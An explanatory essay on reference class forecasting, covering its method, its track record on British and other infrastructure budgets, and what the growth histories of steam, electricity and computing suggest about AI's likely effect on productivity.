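# Forecasting the effects of AI from past technologies when AI changes the institutions that adapt to it

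## What is reference class forecasting, and why is it hard to apply to AI?

Reference class forecasting predicts how a new case will turn out from the recorded outcomes of similar past cases. A city planning a tram line, for example, can base its initial budget on what earlier tram lines finally cost instead of on its engineers' drawings. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the method in the 1970s, and planners of roads and railways adopted it in the 2000s. Economists and AI researchers reason similarly, though usually less formally, when they predict how AI will affect growth or jobs. They look at what industrialization, electricity and computers did and how long it took. These forecasts assume that firms, workers and governments will adapt roughly as they did before, an assumption tram planners rarely have to think about.

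### The inside view and the outside view

The standard illustration is a story Kahneman tells about himself in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making, and he put together a team to write it. One member was Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had an outline, a couple of chapters and a few sample lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how much longer the draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

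Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams had done after reaching the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent of the teams he knew of had never finished and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the current team's skills and resources as slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but no one ever used it.

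Fox already knew all of this when he wrote down his own guess, which fell in the same optimistic range as everyone else's. Kahneman and Tversky called the two ways of thinking the inside view and the outside view. An inside view is a forecast based on the details and causal workings of the case itself. The team took this view when it extrapolated from the number of chapters it planned and the time the first two had taken. An outside view, like Fox's second answer, is a forecast based on the outcomes of similar past cases. The curriculum teams Fox remembered were the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their outcomes to predict it. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within the reference class, so the base rate of giving up was 40 percent.

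Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this case a fluke and does not offer it as evidence for the method. In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking* (2007), a class he gave to technology executives and scientists, he adds that he has told the story so often that he no longer knows whether he remembers the event or the story. He argues that a big plan can fail in many ways, each too unlikely to worry about on its own, and that people who concentrate on the plan do not add them up. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. The outcomes of past projects already reflect the strikes, illnesses and late deliveries that nobody listed in advance.

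People resist reference class forecasting because it requires them to set aside most of what they know about their own case. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, a 2022 overview, describes one form of this resistance, uniqueness bias, which is the tendency to see one's own case as more unusual than it is. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, named the bias in work that the overview summarizes. A mayor who ignores the cost of other cities' metros because "our soil is different" shows this bias, even if the soil really is different. Many people say that AI is unlike any earlier technology. Some of them may be biased and some may be right, and we can't tell which just from knowing that the bias exists.

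### The procedure, worked on a budget

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), Kahneman and Tversky set out a five-step procedure for correcting experts' forecasts. They published the procedure more widely in 1979. Four of the steps are enough to show the logic. The budget figures below come from *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009).

1. Choose a reference class. A rail authority that needs a budget collects past rail projects. The class has to be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, and these two demands pull against each other. For a new novel, the class could be the author's other books, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general.
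2. Obtain the distribution of outcomes. The authority finds out what those projects finally cost, including the spread from cheapest to dearest. Suppose the average was $7 billion.
3. Place the new case in the distribution. Someone who knows only that this is a rail project of that kind should guess $7 billion. Kahneman calls this the baseline prediction.
4. Adjust for known differences. The authority's own planners, who know the route, expect $4 billion. Their knowledge should pull the forecast away from the average, but only as far as such estimates have proved reliable.

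The last step has a formula. Let *r* be the correlation between planners' past estimates and actual outcomes, where 0 means that the estimates carried no information and 1 means that they tracked outcomes perfectly. Then

forecast = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average).

With *r* = 0.6, the forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = $5.2 billion. With *r* = 0, the authority would budget the full $7 billion, and it could trust its planners' $4 billion only with *r* = 1.

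When there is no record of past estimates, Kahneman and Tversky suggest a rougher way to estimate *r*. The expert estimates how often she would correctly say which of two cases will come out higher, then doubles that share and subtracts one. A publisher who could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time gets 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. If she expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies and such novels sell 4,000 on average, she should forecast 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

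Knowing the particulars of a case also narrows the range of plausible outcomes less than most people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, if the particulars have a correlation of *r* with the outcome, the range for that case is √(1 − *r*²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. At *r* = 0.4, a fairly useful correlation, the range is only 8 percent narrower.

Kahneman and Tversky accept that a procedure like this will almost never predict an exceptional outcome, which an expert may object to. They argue that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly declaring many ordinary cases exceptional, and that in most situations this does more harm than good.

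British transport planners use a simpler version. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes how the Department for Transport forecasts the percentage by which a project will exceed its budget, rather than its total cost. For roads, the reference class held 172 completed projects, and 80 percent of them overran by 32 percent or less. A team that estimates a motorway at £100 million and accepts a one-in-five risk of overspending therefore asks for £132 million. If it accepts an even chance, it asks for £115 million. Planners may add a smaller percentage only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did.

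The choice of quantity can create a reference class where none seemed to exist. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that development projects in different technologies seem impossible to compare by cost but can be compared by how far they overran. Forecasters of AI do something similar when they ask how many years passed between an invention and its widespread use. They can compare steam engines and computers this way, even though the two have little in common as machines.

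Dan Lovallo and Kahneman brought the outside view to business readers in "Delusions of Success", a 2003 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. They attributed bad forecasts mainly to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating the time, cost and risk of one's own plans while overestimating the benefits. Commenting on the article, Flyvbjerg (2013) praised the diagnosis but thought it underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. Past outcomes are a check on both problems because forecasters can't change what earlier projects cost. But the check works only if someone wants an accurate forecast, and a city competing for national funds gains nothing by being the only one to submit an honest estimate.

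### What people forecast about AI this way

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for forecasting when AI will reach broadly human-level abilities, describes a base-rate framework that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2021. The framework treats the history of attempts to develop transformative technologies as a series of trials and applies Laplace's law of succession. In its simplest form, the law puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. If each year is a trial, after fifty years of failure the chance of success in the next year would be about 2 percent. Davidson varies the starting probability and what counts as a trial. His framework usually gives later arrival dates than inside-view models do.

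How AI affects society once it exists is a different question. People have asked it mostly about economic growth, the speed of adoption, jobs, and how governments respond.

Forecasts of economic growth with AI differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios with a historical trend of 2.07 percent a year for the world economy. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects only a modest boost from AI, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. At 30 percent, the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with about 34 years at the trend rate. Economists call growth this fast "explosive", which means at least ten times today's rate, though some studies use a fixed threshold such as 15 or 30 percent a year.

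These numbers usually rest on an estimate of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A bakery that bakes 10 percent more bread with the same staff and ovens has raised its TFP by 10 percent. How far AI can raise TFP across a whole economy depends partly on weak links, which are tasks that limit total output because other tasks cannot easily replace them. If software designs a new drug in a day but patient trials still take years, the trials determine how soon the drug is available. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that could run most farms, factories and laboratories would probably qualify.

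When forecasters estimate the speed of adoption, the reference class they use most often is general-purpose technologies, which most industries use, which keep improving and which lead to further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. For each such technology, historians can measure an adoption lag, the time between its invention and its use in a given place or industry. Past lags were often decades long, which is why many people expect AI to spread slowly.

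The most direct data comparing AI with past technologies are about jobs. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, from the American research institution Brookings, reports work with the Budget Lab at Yale on the 33 months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers measured how quickly the mix of occupations in the American workforce was changing and compared it with the same measure after the arrival of computers and of the internet. The mix had changed only marginally faster in the ChatGPT period, and the faster change had begun before the launch. The researchers interpret this as the usual gradual pattern, which they attribute to the investment, cultural change and regulation that adoption requires. They point out that the measure covers the whole economy, so it could miss a sharp loss of jobs among, say, translators or people in their first jobs. The data also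 stop in mid-2025.

Governments' favourite precedent for AI is nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews articles on questions such as whether the world should have an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Many scholars doubt that the institution would transfer, because the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules and because AI is intangible and changes quickly. The review also cites a 2021 paper by Zaidi and Dafoe on the "n=1 problem". A forecaster with one past case cannot get beyond the second step of reference class forecasting, since a single outcome gives no distribution. The forecaster can still use the case as an analogy to suggest what might go wrong, but not to estimate how often.

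### The difficulty with AI

Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions, such as when an effective cure for leukemia will be found, are "essentially unique", with little or no record of similar cases. Flyvbjerg also concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. AI has this problem to some degree. Even if everyone agreed on the right list of past technologies, forecasting from them would still be hard because AI can change the institutions that adapt to it.

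Institutions here are the organisations and rules through which a society adapts: firms, labour markets and states. For example, a law that only a licensed doctor may sign a prescription affects how a hospital can use diagnostic software, however good the software is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which draws on institutional economics, counts customs and social norms as institutions alongside laws and contracts, and argues that existing institutions may determine how people and AI come to work together in a given region.

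This makes it hard to say what a past technology did. *AI is (not) the new* (2026), a paper on historical analogies for AI, separates structural consequences, which come from the technology, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and human choices. The printing press could make thousands of identical copies of a text wherever anyone set one up, which was a structural consequence, but what people and governments did with the copies was contingent. Historical adoption lags and growth rates combine both kinds of consequence.

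The mixture does no harm as long as the institutional part doesn't change. Forecasters need invariance, which means that a relationship stays the same when the surrounding conditions change. The link between a pendulum's length and the time of its swing is invariant, but the link between a bank's deposits and its number of tellers broke down after the cash machine arrived. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series of data. For example, a century of flood records for a river stops being a good guide once engineers build a dam upstream, even though the records are still correct. Kahneman and Tversky observed that experts tend to assume normal conditions without saying so, and will admit, if pressed, that "all bets are off" when conditions change drastically.

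Suppose factories once needed forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors. That delay depended on both the motor and the managers, unions, banks and regulators who rebuilt work around it. AI may change both the tool and the way these groups do the rebuilding.

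## How well does the method work, and how is a class chosen?

Reference class forecasting is easiest to judge on road and rail projects, because governments have records of what hundreds of them finally cost, and the way ministries and builders deliver them changes slowly. If the method failed there, nobody would have much reason to trust it on AI. It has mostly done well, though the best-known figure in its favour suggests a larger improvement than the evidence supports.

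### British budgets before and after 2003

In 2003 Britain became the first country to require the method for large public projects. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, checked the results with 107 transport projects that each cost more than $100 million. Planners had used the method for the 39 British projects but not for the 68 American ones. The British projects went over budget by an average of 5 percent, compared with 38 percent before the requirement.

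The 38 percent comes from *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), which the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald wrote for the Treasury, not from any of the 107 projects. Park used the review's figure because British departments keep project records for only about six years, which made it impossible to examine the older projects. The review covered 50 projects, including hospitals, prisons and military communications as well as roads.

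A before-and-after comparison can show that budgets became more accurate at around the time the rule changed, but not that the rule was the reason, because other things may have changed too. Mott MacDonald had already noticed that estimates were becoming less optimistic, and credited better risk management and more careful early planning.

The two studies also measured overruns from different starting points. Park compared the final cost with the budget at the time construction was approved. Mott MacDonald mostly used earlier, rougher business cases, whose estimates are further off. In *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, Oxford Global Projects (2020) put the average overrun on roads at 22 percent from the final business case, 25 percent from the one before it and 48 percent from the first. The starting point could therefore explain 3 to 26 of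 the 33 points by which the average fell. The mix of projects probably explains little, because most of Park's British projects were roads, and so were most of Mott MacDonald's conventionally procured standard civil engineering projects, which had overrun by 44 percent.

Part of the fall also comes from measuring overruns against a higher estimate. Suppose planners estimate a road at £100 million and it ends up costing £138 million. British road planners used a 15 percent uplift for an even chance of staying within budget. Adding it would raise the estimate to £115 million and cut the overrun from 38 to 20 percent, although the road would cost the same. The ministry still benefits from knowing the likelier price. But an uplift of that size could not have brought the average overrun down to 5 percent on its own.

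Park compared the British projects with American ones to account for changes over time, such as better construction techniques. American planners used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random combinations of a project's possible mishaps to estimate how widely the cost could vary. They set budgets that should have been enough 70 percent of the time, and 53 percent of the projects stayed within them. The British set budgets that should have been enough 50 percent of the time, and 62 percent of their projects stayed within them. After Park adjusted the British budgets to the American level of caution, the average overrun was 12 points lower in Britain, a difference that chance alone would produce about 3 times in 100. For roads alone it was about 9 times in 100, which is weaker evidence than researchers usually accept. Park has no American figures from before 2003,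 so we can't tell whether the two countries already differed. The method probably improved British budgets, but we don't know by how much.

Monte Carlo simulation can go wrong because its inputs are people's guesses about possible mishaps. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias*, the company building the tram line used it to calculate a risk allowance of just under £49 million. That should have been enough nine times out of ten, but moving pipes and cables alone went about £50 million over budget.

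### Did the uplifts change how people behaved?

A published uplift could change the projects it applies to. Planners who know that an official will add 15 percent can lower their estimates beforehand, and builders who know that the budget is larger can spend more. Flyvbjerg warned the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry that "if the money is there, it's going to be spent". He suggested holding the extra money in a reserve that is hard to draw on, as the British government does for its major projects, or using contracts in which the builder shares both savings and overspending.

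There is very little direct evidence on either effect. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, treats both as questions for future research. It points out that if planners lower their estimates each time, the distorted figures enter the reference class and make later forecasts less accurate too.

In Park's data, the median British project came in about 5 percent under budget, and one came in 58 percent under. If planners had lowered their estimates by as much as the uplift added, overruns should have stayed roughly the same, and if builders had always spent whatever was available, few projects would have finished well below budget. This is indirect evidence that neither effect can have been complete, though both may have occurred to some extent.

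Higher estimates can also stop projects from going ahead. Jenkins and colleagues, whose work Cantarelli and colleagues summarize, applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. It would have stopped some that lost money but also some that proved worthwhile, and overall it would not have improved the economic results. Rejecting projects also leaves gaps in the record, because nobody learns what a rejected dam would have cost.

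### Results from other studies

Most of the studies that Cantarelli and colleagues collected favour the method. But many are small, and many apply it to projects that had already finished, which is easier than forecasting a project whose sponsors are still seeking funding.

The largest building study they describe covers 420 public buildings in Turkey. Bayram and Al-Jibouri found that uplifts from the reference class brought the original estimates closer to the final cost. The method was the most accurate one they tried before the detailed design existed. Once the design was complete, statistical models that used the project's own details did better. This fits the idea that the outside view is most useful when people know little about the case.

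Batselier and Vanhoucke tested reference class forecasting on a single construction project, using four nested classes that ranged from construction projects in general to office finishing works only. They compared the results with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which projects the final cost from the progress and spending so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate and the most stable method, but only when the class was similar enough to the project. One project is too little evidence to show which method is best in general, but it does show that reference class forecasting can do better or worse than the alternatives on the same project, depending on the class.

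Other results are less favourable. Fridgeirsson examined 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no clear reason to adopt the method, because the road administration's forecasts were already fairly accurate. The method corrects consistent bias, and the Icelandic forecasts had little of it. Themsen followed a Danish project worth billions of kroner over several years and found that the method did not improve its cost estimates. He argued that a statistical correction does not remove the interests of the people who produce and adjust such estimates.

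The evidence also covers only a narrow range of subjects. A 2017 review cited by Cantarelli and colleagues found no experimental, statistically validated research on the method outside engineering projects. Forecasts of how a whole economy will respond to a technology are very different from anything researchers have tested.

Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika and others reject the explanation behind the method, arguing that complexity, uncertainty and the ordinary limits of forecasting explain most overruns better than optimism does. They note that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that teams on large projects may cancel out individual bias. Some critics also object that past data can measure known risks but can't account for new kinds of surprises.

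The cause of past overruns makes little difference to a forecast as long as conditions stay the same. If similar roads overran by 20 percent, then 20 percent is a reasonable correction whether the reason was wishful thinking or difficult ground. The cause matters when something changes. For example, a ministry that replaces its optimistic planners with careful ones should drop the correction if optimism caused the overruns and keep it if difficult ground did. A forecaster can't tell which it was from a list of past overruns, or learn why adoption lags were long from a list of past lags.

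### How many cases, and how similar?

For a project like Edinburgh's tram, there is a sharp trade-off between how similar the past cases are and how many there are. Tram lines in hilly northern European cities would closely match a new line there, but there may be only three. Including all urban rail projects would provide hundreds of cases, many of which have little in common with Edinburgh's.

We can calculate what the small class costs. Let *s* be the standard deviation, which measures how widely the cases scatter around their average, and let *n* be the number of cases. The uncertainty of the estimated average, called the standard error, is

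standard error = *s* / √*n*.

In Park's British sample, the standard deviation of overruns was about 40 percentage points. The standard error of the average is therefore about 23 points with 3 cases (40/√3) and about 2.3 points with 300 cases (40/√300), so a hundred times as many cases makes the average only ten times as precise. With 300 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 4.5 points on either side of the average. With 3 cases that had the same standard deviation, it would extend nearly 100 points on either side, partly because three cases give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

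The formula assumes that the cases are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect another. Forecasters who compare AI with industrialization, electricity and computing have three cases, and those are not independent, since computers run on electricity.

Adding cases improves our estimate of the average much more than it narrows the range for a single new project. The typical distance between a new project's outcome and the forecast is *s*√(1 + 1/*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of outcomes and *n* is the number of cases. This is about 46 points with 3 cases and 40 with 300. Even an excellent reference class therefore leaves a wide range of possible outcomes, but a large one gives a reliable picture of that range, including how often disasters happen.

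A broad class can be the better choice. Suppose a forecaster can use either 3 close matches or 300 looser ones, and the scatter is 40 points in both groups. The mean of the 300 will be closer to the truth on average unless the looser cases differ systematically from the close ones by more than about 23 points. This large allowance explains why practitioners often prefer broad classes. But the forecaster doesn't know how big the systematic difference is and can't estimate it precisely from three close matches.

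Oxford Global Projects faced this choice when it updated the British uplifts for the Department for Transport. It used statistical tests to decide which projects to pool, and it regarded fewer than 20 cases as too few. Several tests showed that overruns on its 202 British road projects followed a different pattern from those abroad, so it recommended a separate British class for roads. It had only 18 British rail projects, and these did not differ significantly from foreign ones, so it recommended the international class of 355 projects for rail.

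A test with few cases can miss real differences. The consultancy had only six British bridges and tunnels, which overran by 60 percent on average, compared with 28 percent for the international class. The difference was not statistically significant, and the consultancy recommended the international figures while acknowledging that British data were scarce. That may well be the right decision, but it was due in large part to the lack of data. The *Peer review of optimism bias research report* judged the analysis rigorous overall but questioned whether the results suited smaller projects, because the data came mainly from large ones.

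The choice of class can change a budget greatly. In 2004 the British rail class held 46 projects, and the uplift needed for an even chance of staying within budget was 40 percent. With 355 projects, it was 19 percent. On a railway with a base estimate of £1 billion, the difference is £210 million.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer avoid drawing a hard boundary around the class by counting every case and giving more weight to those most similar to the one being forecast. In their experiments, this produced better forecasts than regression models. Someone still has to decide what makes two cases similar.

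### Why the data alone do not pick a class

Choosing a class is an old problem in philosophy. The English logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, deciding whether to move to Madeira. In his example, nine in ten English people become less healthy there, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis improve. Smith belongs to both groups, so two correct statistics support opposite decisions. Every person or event belongs to countless classes, and the base rate can differ in each of them.

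Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, this means finding out what happened to consumptive English people in Madeira. If nobody has counted them, Reichenbach advises collecting the data. This is sensible when there are more data to collect, but otherwise the rule gives no way to choose between the English and the consumptives. It also leaves open how many cases are enough for the statistics to be reliable.

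The philosopher Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects all the main accounts of probability, including those that treat probability as a personal degree of belief rather than a frequency. He argues that an account avoids the problem only if it is too uninformative to explain why probabilities should guide our decisions. His own solution is to treat every probability as conditional. Smith then has no single probability of improving, only one given that he is English, another given that he is consumptive, and so on. Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical question open, because Smith still has to decide which probability to act on.

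Forecasters who make many similar predictions can learn which reference class works better. If two classes give different uplifts for the same fifty roads, a ministry can wait for the roads to open, see which uplift was closer, and use that class for the next fifty. AI belongs to the classes of both general-purpose technologies and computer software, which may suggest different speeds of adoption. But society will go through the arrival of AI only once, and by the time the outcome shows which class was better, the forecast will have lost most of its use.

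### Where the method has succeeded

The successes in transport and construction had three conditions in common.

The method relies on many completed cases. The 2020 update of the British uplifts drew on 977 finished road projects, but AI has only a handful of predecessors with a comparable reach across the economy.

**A measurable outcome.** A road project has a written cost estimate and a final bill, so anyone can calculate the overrun. Economists can measure growth and AI adoption, but they have no comparable measure of how well a government or a labour market has adapted to AI.

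A class of past cases can guide a forecast only if the process that produced their outcomes is stable. The rail class includes projects from as far back as 1964, which are useful today only if surveys, land purchases and tunnelling still go wrong in roughly the same ways. Cantarelli and colleagues warn that unforeseen developments can make an old class misleading even for ordinary projects. Forecasts of AI's effects may not meet this condition, however many past cases there are, because firms and governments can use AI itself to change how they adapt.

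## What do industrialization, electricity and computing predict for AI?

Economic historians estimate that steam, electricity and computers each took decades to have a large effect on productivity growth. Even at its peak, none added as much as two percentage points a year to the growth of a whole economy. The usual historical forecast applies these figures to AI and predicts a modest boost to growth, with a very wide margin of error.

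### What each technology added to growth

The estimates come mostly from growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker into parts and assigns each part a cause. A technology contributes in two ways: workers get more of the new machines, and the sector that supplies them becomes more productive. Each effect counts in proportion to the technology's size in the economy:

contribution = (machines' share of income × growth in machines per worker) + (sector's share of output × sector's TFP growth).

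Britain's early railways show how much income shares matter. Between 1830 and 1850, railway capital per worker grew by nearly 23 percent a year. But railway profits made up only 0.6 percent of national income, so this investment added just 0.14 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker.

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003), is the source for the figures in this paragraph. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam supplied no more power than water wheels until about 1830. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870, after engineers learned to build reliable high-pressure boilers. Crafts estimates that steam engines and railways together added 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1760–1800, 0.02 in 1800–30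 and 0.20 in 1830–50. Their contribution peaked at 0.38 in 1850–70, about 80 years after Watt's patent, and about two-thirds of that came from railways. It then fell to 0.21.

Electricity raised productivity sooner. The first commercial power stations opened around 1880, but American factories gained little until the 1920s because their owners first had to redesign them. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (2003) report that manufacturing productivity, measured relative to labour and capital combined, grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

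*Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) estimates that electricity added 0.54 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in the American economy outside farming from 1899 to 1929, a quarter of the total. Additional electrical equipment contributed 0.24 points, and rising productivity in the electrical industries contributed 0.06. The other 0.24 came from spillovers, which are gains that electricity made possible elsewhere, such as better factory layouts.

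For computing, Crafts used estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the US Federal Reserve. Computers, software and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 percentage points to annual American productivity growth in 1974–90, 0.87 in 1991–95 and 1.79 in 1996–2001. The 1996–2001 surge came about 25 years after Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971.

| Technology | Start of the clock | Largest measured contribution | Wait | Points a year |
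|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–70 | about 80 years | 0.38 |
| Electricity, US | First power stations, about 1880 | 1920s | about 40 years | 0.54 (average for 1899–1929) |
| Computing, US | First microprocessor, 1971 | 1996–2001 | about 25 years | 1.79 |

Crafts concludes that the wait for productivity gains has shortened over time. Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, also find a long lag in all three cases. But the length of each wait depends on the starting date chosen. If steam's wait began when Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, it lasted about 140 years. If computing's began with the electronic machines of the 1940s, it lasted about 50 years, longer than electricity's.

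The last column has a similar problem, because it compares figures that historians calculated differently. Only electricity's 0.54 includes spillovers. Without them, electricity contributed 0.30, less than steam. Its figure is also an average over thirty years, most of them before the main productivity gains, whereas computing's covers only six boom years. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.1 points to each of computing's two components. Computing would still come first after these corrections, but by a smaller margin.

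The three technologies differ more in speed than in total effect. If the yearly figures are added up, steam raised British output per worker by about a fifth between 1830 and 1910, and computing raised American output per worker by somewhat more than a quarter in under thirty years.

### How long countries took to adopt new technologies

Three cases are very few, so economists have also studied a larger set of technologies, though only on the narrower question of how long countries took to adopt them. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates these lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

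For most technologies nobody recorded the date of first use in each country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of later growth. In their model, use rises steeply at first, because each new version of a technology adds a lot when there are few others, and then the curve flattens. Suppose two countries generate the same amount of electricity per person, but one started early and adopted it lightly, while the other started late and adopted it heavily. The late starter's curve will still be bending sharply, and the economists can use that bend to estimate when it began.

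An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), puts the average adoption lag at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years, so neither a 10-year nor an 80-year lag was unusual. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation, and differences between countries only 18 percent. This is discouraging for AI forecasters, because they cannot learn from past technologies how a new one will differ.

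Comin and Hobijn found that adoption lags shortened throughout both centuries, so the acceleration began long before computers or modern globalization. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. The average lag is 41 years, but it falls from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000. Some of this drop may be an artefact, because a technology from 2005 can't yet have a lag of 50 years, and countries that haven't adopted it may not appear in the data.

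Shorter adoption lags also do not mean that the benefits come equally fast. The long wait in American factories came after electricity had already arrived. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use technologies only 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. The gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries has narrowed over two centuries, while the gap in how deeply they eventually use a technology has widened, according to Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*

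Some evidence suggests that countries catch up faster than they used to. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use of a given technology converged three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. AI reaches users through phones and computers they already own, so its adoption lag may be close to zero in many places. Even so, a short lag would be of little help in predicting when AI will raise productivity.

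### Two forecasts from one formula

In 2024 economists published two forecasts of AI's effect on TFP that use the same formula and differ by a factor of ten. One is by Daron Acemoglu of MIT. The other is by the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*. The formula is

TFP gain over ten years = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labour share.

The exposed share is the fraction of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do or speed up. The profitable share is the part of those tasks where using AI would be worth the money. The cost saving is the average reduction in labour costs on those tasks, and the labour share converts it into a saving on total costs. The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which is roughly that a cost saving in one activity raises an economy's TFP in proportion to that activity's weight in GDP. If AI cuts the cost of work worth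 2 percent of GDP by a tenth, TFP rises by about 0.2 percent.

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page with an adjustable version of the formula, has the two sets of inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
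| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

No single input explains the gap, because Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value than Acemoglu for each of the first three inputs, and the differences multiply. They meant to keep Acemoglu's figure for the labour share, which they give as 57 percent, but the Stone Center lists his figure as 53.5 percent.

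The biggest disagreement is about exposure. Acemoglu's 20 percent matches a study of which job tasks a language model could speed up substantially. Aghion and Bunel took their 60 percent from a study of the abilities that jobs require. That figure is a share of jobs, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar.

Both profitable shares derive from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, which found that American firms would save money by using the software in only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel object that this effectively assumes AI will not get any cheaper. They cite a 2022 estimate by Besiroglu and Hobbhahn that computing costs were falling by 22 percent a year, a pace that would raise the share to about 50 percent within ten years. AI will surely get cheaper, but replacing Acemoglu's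 23 percent with 50 percent and leaving his other inputs alone raises his forecast only to 0.14 points a year.

Acemoglu estimated the cost saving by averaging the results of two experiments, one with customer service staff and one with professional writers. Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which programmers worked 56 percent faster, and used a longer-run result for customer service. These experiments all tested tools from 2023 or earlier, so today's savings on the same tasks are probably larger.

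Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by using the lowest and highest plausible values for every input. Acemoglu's forecast is the bottom of their range.

Their second method extrapolates from history instead of using the formula. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8 percent a year in 1899–1913 and by 3.1 percent in 1921–32, as electricity spread. In the United States, it grew by 1.4 percent a year in 1984–95 and by 2.2 percent in 1996–2007, as computing spread. Annual productivity growth should rise by 1.3 percentage points if AI resembles electricity and by 0.8 points if it resembles computing.

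This method credits the whole acceleration to one technology, although many other things changed in Europe after the First World War. The assumption is more plausible for computing. In Oliner and Sichel's figures, computing's contribution to productivity growth rose by 0.92 percentage points between 1991–95 and 1996–2001, while total productivity growth rose by 0.89 points.

The two methods give closer results than they seem to. The formula gives gains in TFP, while the historical figures are for labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD study, forecasts AI's effect on both, and its labour productivity figures are about one and a half times its TFP figures. At that ratio, Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points of TFP would be about 1 point of labour productivity, which is between their two historical estimates.

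Aghion and Bunel expect AI's boost to productivity growth to end once the whole economy has adopted the technology. After the computing wave, American productivity growth fell to 1.0 percent a year in 2008–17, lower than before the wave.

Neither forecast includes the possibility that AI will speed up invention itself, which Aghion and Bunel think could raise growth permanently. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, considers this the most important parallel with the Industrial Revolution. He thinks the Industrial Revolution's lasting contribution was a new way of inventing things. Aghion and Bunel also leave out a reason for pessimism, which is that a few large firms control the data and computing power AI needs and could keep competitors out.

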